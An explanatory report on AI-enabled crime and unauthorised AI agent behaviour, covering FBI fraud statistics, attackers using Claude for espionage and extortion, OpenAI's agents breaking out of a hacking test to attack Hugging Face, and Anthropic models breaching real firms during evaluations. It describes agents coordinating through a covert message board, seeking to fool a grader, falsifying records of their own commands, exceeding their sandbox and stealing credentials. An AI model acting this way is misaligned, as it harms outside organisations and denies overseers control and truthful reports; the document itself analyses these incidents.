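If danger depends on what a system can reach, people can reduce it without understanding the model. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which spread gradually as organisations learned to use them. They distinguish a model's capability from its power to affect the world, and in their view people decide how much power to give it. They expect much of the control to come from familiar engineering measures around the model, such as restricted access, monitoring and ways of stopping it when it fails. They also expect organisations to try a system on unimportant work before trusting it with anything critical.

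The Wikipedia bots offer some support for this view. The rules, goals and technology were nearly the same in every language, but the bots on the German Wikipedia worked together much more efficiently than those on the Portuguese one. The researcher attributes the difference to the people who ran the bots.

Bengio and colleagues are less optimistic about the people in charge. They argue that companies and countries compete to build ever more autonomous systems, and that this competition favours the more dangerous ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that failures are expensive, so companies have good reasons to hold back products that fail.

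Which of them is right depends largely on who a failure harms. A company will quickly revoke an agent's access if the agent deletes the company's own accounts. In the example of the stranger's server, however, the user gets the price list and an unrelated manufacturer loses a day's work. The user has much less reason to be careful, and may never find out about the damage. Control through deployment is therefore likely to be weakest when the victim is an outsider, unless the law or an insurer makes the user pay for the damage.

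Customers' caution can also come too late. It would not have protected the victims of the 2026 incidents at Anthropic, in which the agents reached outside companies during tests. The argument for controlling deployments therefore has to cover developers' own testing.

### One failure in 100,000

A user may reasonably ignore a failure that a company serving millions of users cannot. Suppose that one agent task in 100,000 goes seriously wrong and that people run a million tasks a day. These figures are only an illustration, but they show what large numbers do to a small risk. The expected number of failures is 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10 a day. If the tasks fail independently of one another, the probability of a day without any failure is:

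(1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ e^−10 ≈ 0.000045

The probability of at least one failure in a day is therefore 1 − e^−10, or about 99.995%. A day without a failure would occur about once every 60 years. Nobody could predict which tasks would fail on a given day, but the total would be fairly steady, between 4 and 16 on about 96% of days.

A developer would need about 300,000 test runs for a 95% chance of seeing such a fault at least once. Users would complete that many tasks in just over seven hours.

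The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a million copies of one model share the same faults. If a popular website changes its layout in a way that confuses the model, thousands of agents may fail on the same morning. Failures could still average ten a day, but if they came in batches of 1,000, there would be only one batch about every 100 days. A month without failures would then be weak evidence of safety, since there would be about a 74% chance of one even with this failure rate.

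The danger also depends on what "seriously wrong" means. Customer service could handle ten wrongly booked train tickets a day, but ten wiped hospital databases would be a national emergency. People doing the same million tasks by hand would make serious mistakes too, so ten failures a day is not in itself a reason to avoid using agents, though it is a reason not to treat rare failures as negligible.

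### Where to put the guard

Unpredictability adds to danger indirectly, by making precautions harder to place. The owner of a circular saw knows where the blade is and puts the guard there. An agent that needs last year's price for a machine part might find it on a public page, write to the manufacturer, buy a market report or log in to somebody else's server. If its owner knew it would choose the server, blocking that one address would be enough. Otherwise, the owner has to block whole classes of action, for instance by allowing only a short list of websites, which also blocks many harmless routes. Owners who want to keep those routes leave the harmful one open too.

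The calculation of ten failures a day also depended on knowing the failure rate, which may be unknown for a new kind of system. Bengio and colleagues apply the precautionary principle, under which people should assess a risk carefully before taking it if the possible harm is extreme and nobody can establish its likelihood. On its own, this principle would count against almost any new technology, since somebody can always imagine a catastrophe, so they also cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10%. Those answers are opinions about systems that did not exist at the time, and they provide little evidence about the agents that people use to book tickets.

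Precautions are easier when people consider what kind of act might occur instead of trying to predict the exact act. A fire insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down this year, but it knows roughly how many will and can require smoke alarms in every house it insures. Similarly, nobody could have predicted which of the thousands of items on sale the Random Darknet Shopper would buy sixth, but anyone who knew the market could have expected it to buy contraband eventually.

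The law professor Ryan Calo writes in *A Robot Really Committed A Crime* that a panel he sat on had discussed such a case the year before, in which a shopping bot buys things at random and ends up with something illegal. After the real case arose, he argued, in a passage that Splinter quotes, that the artists "could be substantially certain some unlawful outcome would occur". He thought this might make them guilty of an offence that requires only recklessness, though perhaps not of one that requires knowledge. This distinction is already useful for prevention, however courts treat foreseeable harm from AI agents.

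A prediction has to be specific enough to act on but general enough to make in advance. "Something bad will happen" is too vague to suggest a precaution. Knowing that the sixth parcel would contain ten yellow pills would be ideal, but nobody can predict that. The prediction that illegal goods may arrive by post was specific enough for the artists to take legal advice and for the gallery to keep visitors from touching the exhibits. The same locked case would work whether the parcel contained pills or passports.

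People can fail to foresee kinds of harm as well as particular acts. The Wikipedia editors did not expect bots to spend years undoing each other's work, and Anthropic's audits had not covered the combination of circumstances that led to its incidents. Once a case is known, others can prepare for similar ones. Since the incidents of 2026, any developer can foresee that an agent may enter an outsider's computer to finish a task, even if nobody can predict whose.

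## How much crime do people already commit with AI?

In October 2017, King and colleagues searched five academic databases for research on AI as a means of committing crime. They found many articles about how the police could use AI but few about how offenders could. They then worked through a standard handbook of English criminal law, one area of crime at a time. Nine areas, including money laundering and firearms offences, turned up nothing significant, which left five:

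- financial crime, such as market manipulation and price-fixing
- drug offences, such as smuggling with unmanned submarines
- offences against the person, which here meant harassment and torture
- sexual offences, mainly because of a worry that sex robots might encourage them
- theft and fraud, including the use of forged identities

King and colleagues offered two experiments as evidence that AI crime was feasible. In one, two researchers used machine learning to write social media messages tailored to each recipient's profile and past behaviour, and got people to click on a link. A criminal could have put a form behind the link to collect personal details. The other was the simulated market in which a trading program learned to place false orders. Neither experiment defrauded anyone, and King and colleagues noted that there was not yet real-world evidence of AI tricking victims into giving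 up information or access.

That evidence now exists, and their forecasts about fraud have held up best. For example, they expected criminals to imitate voices because Adobe had software that could reproduce a person's speech from a 20-minute recording. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes telephone calls in which criminals use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in distress, and victims reported losing more than $5 million to such scams in 2025. The forecast about torture by interrogation machines had much weaker support, since it relied on a single paper about legal liability.

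King and colleagues did not include computer intrusion among their five areas, although they mentioned machine learning that generates malicious software. The best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026 are computer intrusions.

### How AI helps an offender

AI lowers the cost of each attempt. A fraudster who contacts strangers makes a profit on average if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that a person pays, L is the amount the fraudster then gets, and c is the cost of contacting that person. Suppose a successful fraud brings in $2,000. If each message takes $4 worth of somebody's time to write, the fraudster needs one victim in every 500 people. If software writes the message for two cents, one in 100,000 is enough. It then pays to contact people who would almost always see through the scam.

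Fraudsters used to have to choose between sending many messages and personalising them. Research cited by King and colleagues found that personalised phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords or other details, were four times as successful as generic ones but took much more work. AI can personalise messages with almost no extra work. The FBI describes investment fraudsters who use it to generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its recipient.

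AI can also imitate particular people. Fake investment clubs show videos in which a celebrity or chief executive appears to endorse the scheme. Some job applicants use AI to pose as someone else in online interviews, where their lips may not quite match the voice, or the interviewer may hear a cough without seeing it. The FBI thinks these applicants generally want access to the employer's computer network rather than the salary.

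Offenders can use AI to make up for skills they lack, such as coding or a foreign language. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) mentions a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In a Chinese surveillance operation that Anthropic disclosed a year later, someone who spoke no Arabic used its Claude model to approach people in Syria in their own dialect and translate their replies as they arrived.

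Finally, an offender can delegate the work itself to an AI agent, which lets one person attack several targets at once.

### What the FBI counts

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. In 2025 it received 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 (2.2%) were "AI related", with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

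| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses from this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
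| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Ransomware | 16 | $0 | 0% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

AI-related cases made up only 1% of losses from business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as an executive and asks an employee to transfer money. People often have this crime in mind when they worry about cloned voices. Investment fraud accounted for 71% of all the money lost in AI-related cases.

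The FBI defines "AI related" very broadly, counting any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence. A complaint about a cloned voice would qualify, but so would one from an investor in a fraudulent fund that promised to trade shares using AI, even if the fraudsters had no AI. Such cases make the figure too high as a measure of crime committed with AI.

Other cases make the figure too low. People who receive a fluent email from a fraudster usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it, so they have no reason to mention AI. As imitations improve, fewer victims will notice them, and the figure could fall while offenders use AI more. The FBI points out that investment scams as a whole cost over $8 billion and takes this as evidence that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap between this total and the losses reported as involving AI doesn't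 prove it, because the gap would be just as large if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

The zero for ransomware is mostly due to how the FBI counts losses. Its ransomware figures normally leave out lost business, repairs and staff time, and some victims report no loss at all.

The FBI's data can't show a trend yet, because 2025 was the first year in which it tracked references to AI. Total losses don't show an obvious effect of AI. They rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, but by only 26% in 2025. Even if all AI-related losses in 2025 were new, they would explain only about a fifth of that year's $4.3 billion increase.

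European figures are no better. Europol, the European Union's police agency, said in its 2025 threat assessment that AI is accelerating organised crime, but this was a judgement rather than a count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the harms from scams, fraud and blackmail that use AI-generated content as well documented, but has little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

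### How much of the loss did AI cause?

Even a perfect count of frauds involving AI would not show how much harm AI had caused. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to tidy up his spelling and then takes $50,000 from a retired teacher. The loss involves AI, but if the teacher would have believed the misspelt version too, AI caused none of it. The loss that AI caused is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it:

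Loss caused by AI = loss with AI − loss without AI

Nobody can observe what victims would have lost without AI, and the answer depends heavily on what one assumes about it. Losses averaged about $145,000 in AI-related complaints of investment fraud, compared with $117,000 for other investment frauds. If none of the 4,356 complainants would have lost anything without AI, then AI caused the full $632 million in losses. If all of them would have lost the average amount to an ordinary investment fraud instead, AI caused only the extra $28,000 or so per case, or about $123 million in total.

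The true figure could be even lower, because people who mention AI in a complaint may be richer than other victims or may have fallen for more elaborate schemes. In that case, AI might not explain even the extra $28,000. The true figure could also be higher than $632 million, because the calculation leaves out victims who didn't notice the AI.

Comparing average losses across all types of crime is misleading, because much of the difference comes from the kinds of crime involved. AI-related complaints had an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average of $20,699. But investment fraud, which causes unusually large losses, made up 19% of AI-related complaints and only 7% of all complaints.

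Statistics like these can show that people use AI in crime on a considerable scale. Case records of what the people and the AI each did help show what AI contributes.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

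People chose the targets. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and their software broke each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. The agents then surveyed the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses and reported back. A person had to approve any attempt to break in. People also authorised the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network and made the final decision about which data to take.

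Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. These percentages depend on what one counts. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, the agents spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the result. The human share of the time in these examples was only about 3% to 5%, but the human share of decisions about whom to attack and whether to go ahead was close to 100%.

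This makes GTG-1002 a crime people committed with AI, even though Anthropic described the attack as "largely executed without human intervention at scale". A gang leader who sends others to do a burglary and approves each stage by telephone is still taking part in the crime. The attackers also misled the AI agents about what the job was.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, which a human intruder would be unlikely to do. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which reduced the time they saved, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group relied mostly on ordinary, freely available security tools, and its own programming went into connecting them to the model.

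Some outside experts doubted the story. Dan Tentler, a security researcher, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic's account partly resolves this doubt, since the requests looked like routine security work, which many people ask such models to do. Anthropic could see the requests and its model's replies, so its evidence about the agents' role is fairly strong. But it did not name the victims or publish technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own networks, and outsiders had no way to check the percentages or the claim that a Chinese state group was responsible.

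Anthropic also has conflicting interests in the story. Describing a powerful model advertises the company's product and supports its warnings about AI, but it also requires Anthropic to admit to customers and governments that criminals got past its safeguards.

### Data theft and extortion in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the best-documented criminal case of 2026. It involves several groups of offenders that Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it unless they pay. This time Anthropic published technical traces, so other organisations could check at least some of its claims.

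One French-speaking operator ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. He used the keys that worked to get into most of the organisations he is confirmed to have breached. He also ran a shop for stolen payment cards at a web address that imitated the French national police.

The attacks linked to the wider group did serious damage:

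- From a technology provider, the offenders took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay.
- At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.
- They broke into a company that supplies software to other businesses and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

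After the last of these breaches, the offenders took about 34 hours to copy more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations. These tokens let the holder into an account without a password. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another breach, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

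The offenders often gave an agent a general goal, such as finding valuable data, and left it to work out how the victim's systems were arranged. Anthropic says the operator often may not have understood those systems. The offenders delegated more than in the 2025 campaign, where people approved each escalation. But people still picked the targets, made the extortion demands and kept the proceeds. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies he had broken into and extorted.

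The offenders also stole access to the AI they used. Many businesses use a secret key to access an AI model they pay for, and when the offenders found such a key in a victim's systems, they could use it to run their next attacks. They used one stolen key for about three weeks. The victim paid for the computing, and the activity appeared under the victim's name. This makes AI crime harder to count, because an investigator who starts from the account finds an innocent company.

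Another case shows how widely one offender can now repeat an attack. A Russian-speaking criminal stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one company and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The criminal then broke into the systems of a company in the AI industry and tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in around four days, with small changes for each. The aim was to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to do this, and all of them failed.

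### Would they have managed without AI?

Anthropic uses *uplift* to mean how much more harm offenders do with AI than they would have done without it. It judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Anthropic thinks a lone activist or a scattered group of criminals can now sustain attacks that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

The speed of the ShinyHunters thefts supports this, but there is no comparison group. Anthropic itself notes that many criminals were searching the internet for ways into companies, stealing data and selling access before they had AI. An experienced gang with ordinary scripts can also copy data quickly. Measuring uplift properly would require knowing how long the same job would have taken the same people without an agent.

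Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases for its 2026 report, and that they are not typical misuse. A broader sample is the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was to make tools for attack, such as malicious software, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of the findings by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. About 560 of the accounts (67.3%) did this. These figures count what users asked for, so they do not measure how many went on to harm anyone. They also leave out users whom Anthropic failed to catch, who may be more skilful.

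Press reports add little independent evidence. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, for instance, repeats Anthropic's figures for the stolen tokens.

Experiments can provide the comparison that case reports lack. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

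This matters for fraud, where the offender's main task is to talk somebody into handing over money. In 2019, King and colleagues saw reason to doubt that a bot could manipulate one person over a long period. They expected bots to find susceptible people and a human criminal to take over the conversation. The 2026 result makes that handover look less necessary, but it concerned donations to a real cause, not payments to a thief. A fraudster also has to find victims, get past the bank's checks and move the money out of reach, and a more persuasive script does not do these things for him.

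A laboratory experiment provides evidence to the contrary. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI would help novices acquire biology skills that could be misused. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups and gave them a series of biology tasks. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

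Those percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76, a difference of one person. The result isn't evidence that AI made people worse at laboratory work, and it doesn't rule out a substantial benefit. By a rough calculation from these numbers, the 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a fifth of the control group's rate to nearly three times that rate. Developers have also released much stronger models since mid-2025.

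The result is evidence against the idea that access to a capable chatbot is enough to turn a novice into an expert. It is still compatible with the ShinyHunters case, because stealing data is so different from laboratory work. A data thief can leave nearly every step to an agent, which runs a command, reads the error message and tries again within seconds. A novice in a laboratory has to carry out the instructions by hand, and may not find out for days that something went wrong.

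## What happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack the company, whereas the gangs that used Claude for hacking had chosen the victims themselves. OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

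OpenAI released the fullest account, a technical report, on 26 August 2026 and summarised it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which was released the same day. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later, so the evidence about May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own logs, so it is the best source on the damage.

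### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to find out how dangerous a model could be and what safeguards it needs.

There were 198 tasks (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved. According to METR, ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken in the intended way. That estimate is higher than 22% perhaps because OpenAI's scoring didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag, so its models could "solve" some impossible tasks by other means.

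About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the others. But agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them all use Artifactory, an internal repository of software packages. The repository had its own internet connection, and one agent could leave something there for another to find.

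### Warnings from May to July

On 12 May, during training, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in the repository asking other agents to upload the file. The next day, other agents found notes like this one, and over time the repository became a message board. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so at this stage they could use the repository without hacking anything.

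Agents were already using strangers' Hugging Face accounts six weeks before the July attack. On 13 May, an agent looking for the same file searched Hugging Face with a user's access token that was already exposed online. On 26 May, agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack.

OpenAI's staff saw some of what was happening. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the repository as a message board and as a way into the wider network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

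Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic brought the repository down. Staff investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. The staff blocked the route the agents had used, rebuilt the repository and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, but its own chronology shows that employees had already noticed the board twice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

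### The message board returns

In the new round of tests, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR. Some had found a way back onto the internet by 8 July. That day, agents began leaving each other messages in the names of folders in the repository. The agent that started the most popular message board had concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

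By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly 60 each. If the "tens of thousands" of agents numbered at least 20,000, no more than 6% took part.

No model had solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This may be partly because an agent with an impossible task could work for days, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

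Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. OpenAI's scoring would have accepted these answers. But agents had read the published ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on how the flag was obtained, and they assumed in their written reasoning that OpenAI used it too. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI was not using. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scoring, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on a search for solutions. The attack did not improve the agents' scores.

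The agents divided up the work. One with a large computing budget acted as a coordinator, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. The agents also got in each other's way. In one message, an agent complained that another was blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause. METR could not tell how much the coordination helped overall, although a single agent could not have run some of the experiments.

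METR's count of messages is fairly reliable because it comes from a copy of the repository's contents. Its account of what individual agents did is less certain. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had also falsified the record of their own commands, though the cases METR found were only small tests.

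### The break-in

On 9 July, agents took over a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base outside OpenAI's network. They did not breach Modal's own platform. The next day, an agent found 14 working logins for Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose confidential data, including credentials for the company's internal systems. By that afternoon, another agent could run its own commands there. Before the first of these breakthroughs, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. The share then rose to over 90%, and about 700 agents took part in all. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

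According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. The agents carried these out between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, at an average of more than 160 an hour, day and night. The total includes preparations on other companies' systems. The attack on Hugging Face itself lasted just under two and a half days, from the first disclosure of its data to the last recovered action.

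OpenAI did not knowingly stop any part of the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including its most important coordinators. METR suspects some outside process shut them down but doesn't know what it was. The remaining agents went on to copy private source code until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the break-in with its own AI-assisted monitoring. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but could not say whose system it was or which model it used. The company also reported the attack to the police and other authorities.

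Safeguards on commercial AI models slowed Hugging Face's investigation. The company first tried to analyse the attackers' logs with these models, but the providers' filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to a freely available model on its own computers. OpenAI had turned off the equivalent filters for the agents that carried out the attack.

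On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Agents in ExploitGym runs were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, they gained full control of a group of research servers and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Staff stopped the runs after a security alert that day.

While clearing up on 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same event, a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this exchange his favourite detail.

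OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, responded that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. He was referring to the company, not its agents.

### The damage

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for its databases, cloud accounts, internal messaging and private network. They took a 731-megabyte private file from one user's account, containing material from CyberGym, a hacking test similar to ExploitGym. They also copied some private data, at least partly encrypted, into public areas of the site. Elastic, a security company, reports that Hugging Face found the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to such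 hacking tests, in five datasets.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets and applications, and its published software was clean. People download these files and run them on their own computers, so a corrupted one could have spread the damage to many other organisations. One agent changed a private code repository, but the change never reached the company's working software. OpenAI says the events did not affect its own customers' data.

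The harm was mainly exposed secrets and the work of responding to the attack. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

The agents could have done much more harm, since they held credentials for live databases and had shown that they could alter Hugging Face's computing systems. METR's investigation did not cover whether they would have done worse under other circumstances.

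### What people had decided

Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that no human directed the attack, but humans built the environment, granted the access and set the tasks. METR's findings support the claim that no human directed it. All or nearly all of the agents had started with ordinary ExploitGym tasks, and their instructions were to use only the specified flaw.

But people at OpenAI had made several decisions that made the attack possible:

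- They gave some agents far more computing time to reason than its customers can get.
- They turned off the filters that block hacking in OpenAI's products.
- They left out the standing instructions to stay within bounds that its coding product has, along with a second model that reviews risky actions.
- They connected the agents to a shared repository that could reach the internet.
- They let a run continue after the alert of 27 June, and restarted the tests three days after the outage.

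Some of these choices had a good reason. OpenAI wanted to measure the most a model could do, and filters would have made the model look weaker than it was. But a model without its usual safeguards needs a stronger sandbox and closer monitoring, because little else will stop it.

OpenAI later tested the safeguards that had been missing. In preliminary experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. The reviewing model would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But OpenAI was testing its own products, and the results don't show that the safeguards would have prevented the attack. Even if a hundredfold reduction applied to the 700 attackers, seven would remain, and a single agent found both the logins and the first way into Hugging Face's systems.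 However, most of the 700 joined only after others had shown them how, so stopping a few agents early might have kept hundreds from joining.

California has since sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately omitted protections, "ignored or missed" the signs that its agents had escaped, and should have foreseen the attack. OpenAI's report largely supports the first two allegations, although it describes the signs as missed rather than ignored.

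The claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" is harder to judge. By 6 July, employees had seen agents get onto the internet without permission, organise themselves on a message board and take over a shared system. Anyone who knew all of this could have expected agents to break into something else, though perhaps not expected 700 of them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the July response did not know all of it. This may explain why the tests restarted, but it also means OpenAI was running them without a reliable way to warn the people who could have stopped them.

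## What else have AI agents done without permission, and how often?

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents. By the next day it had found three in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Governments, journalists and outside researchers have since made more cases public, many involving OpenAI's agents.

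### Break-ins during security exercises

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. As in ExploitGym, the model had to retrieve a flag, in this case by breaking into another machine in a fictional scenario. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online. The instructions did not limit where the model could look.

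In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's guide for new programmers, which told them to install a software package that didn't exist. The model created a malicious package with that name and tried to publish it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and at first it needed a phone number to get an email address. Anthropic later found that the model had tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free, disposable email service that PyPI accepted.

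The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's automatic defences removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which automatically installs new packages to check them for malicious code. Mythos 5 obtained some of the company's credentials through the package and used them to get into a database. It had not chosen the company as a target and had no information about it when it published the package.

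In July, Anthropic considered another incident the most serious. In an exercise for Claude Opus 4.7, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web address. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the fictional company and attacked the real one instead, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a fuller account published on 9 September, Anthropic added that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

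In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real, but it seldom stopped when Anthropic replayed the run.

A fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light only in August because the first search had missed a batch of records. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software left it no way to stop. It then found an outside organisation's machine and took control of it with a password stored there. It collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model had used up its computing allowance.

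The two victims that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions. If the company hadn't gone back through its records, these cases might still be unknown.

### Agents that were only looking things up

AI agents have also acted without permission during ordinary research tasks. The nature of the task can't explain those cases, though it might explain the four incidents in which Anthropic had told its models to break into something.

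On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model that was learning to do medical research online got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website that publishes statistics about medical services and medicines. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said the model reached both public and non-public files. Officials said that the site held no individual medical records and that the agent had not compromised the underlying Medicare systems. OpenAI told the agency responsible on 10 September, 12 weeks later, and the government made the incident public about two weeks after that.

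The harm appears modest, but this is among the best-supported cases because the government confirmed the access and OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were involved. A person who knowingly read non-public government files in this way could well be committing an offence.

The non-profit research lab Transluce found a series of similar attempts, nearly all unsuccessful. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) is based on the public records of a free service that opens a web address for a user and checks whether it is safe. Agents had used the service to reach websites that they could not open directly. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published a week later, adds evidence from a Portuguese web archive that agents had used in the same way.

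| Website | Date in 2026 | Information sought | What the agents tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | A photograph | Seven probes for security flaws | No sign of success |
| Data USA | 28 May | Education data | 12 requests containing attacks | No sign of success |
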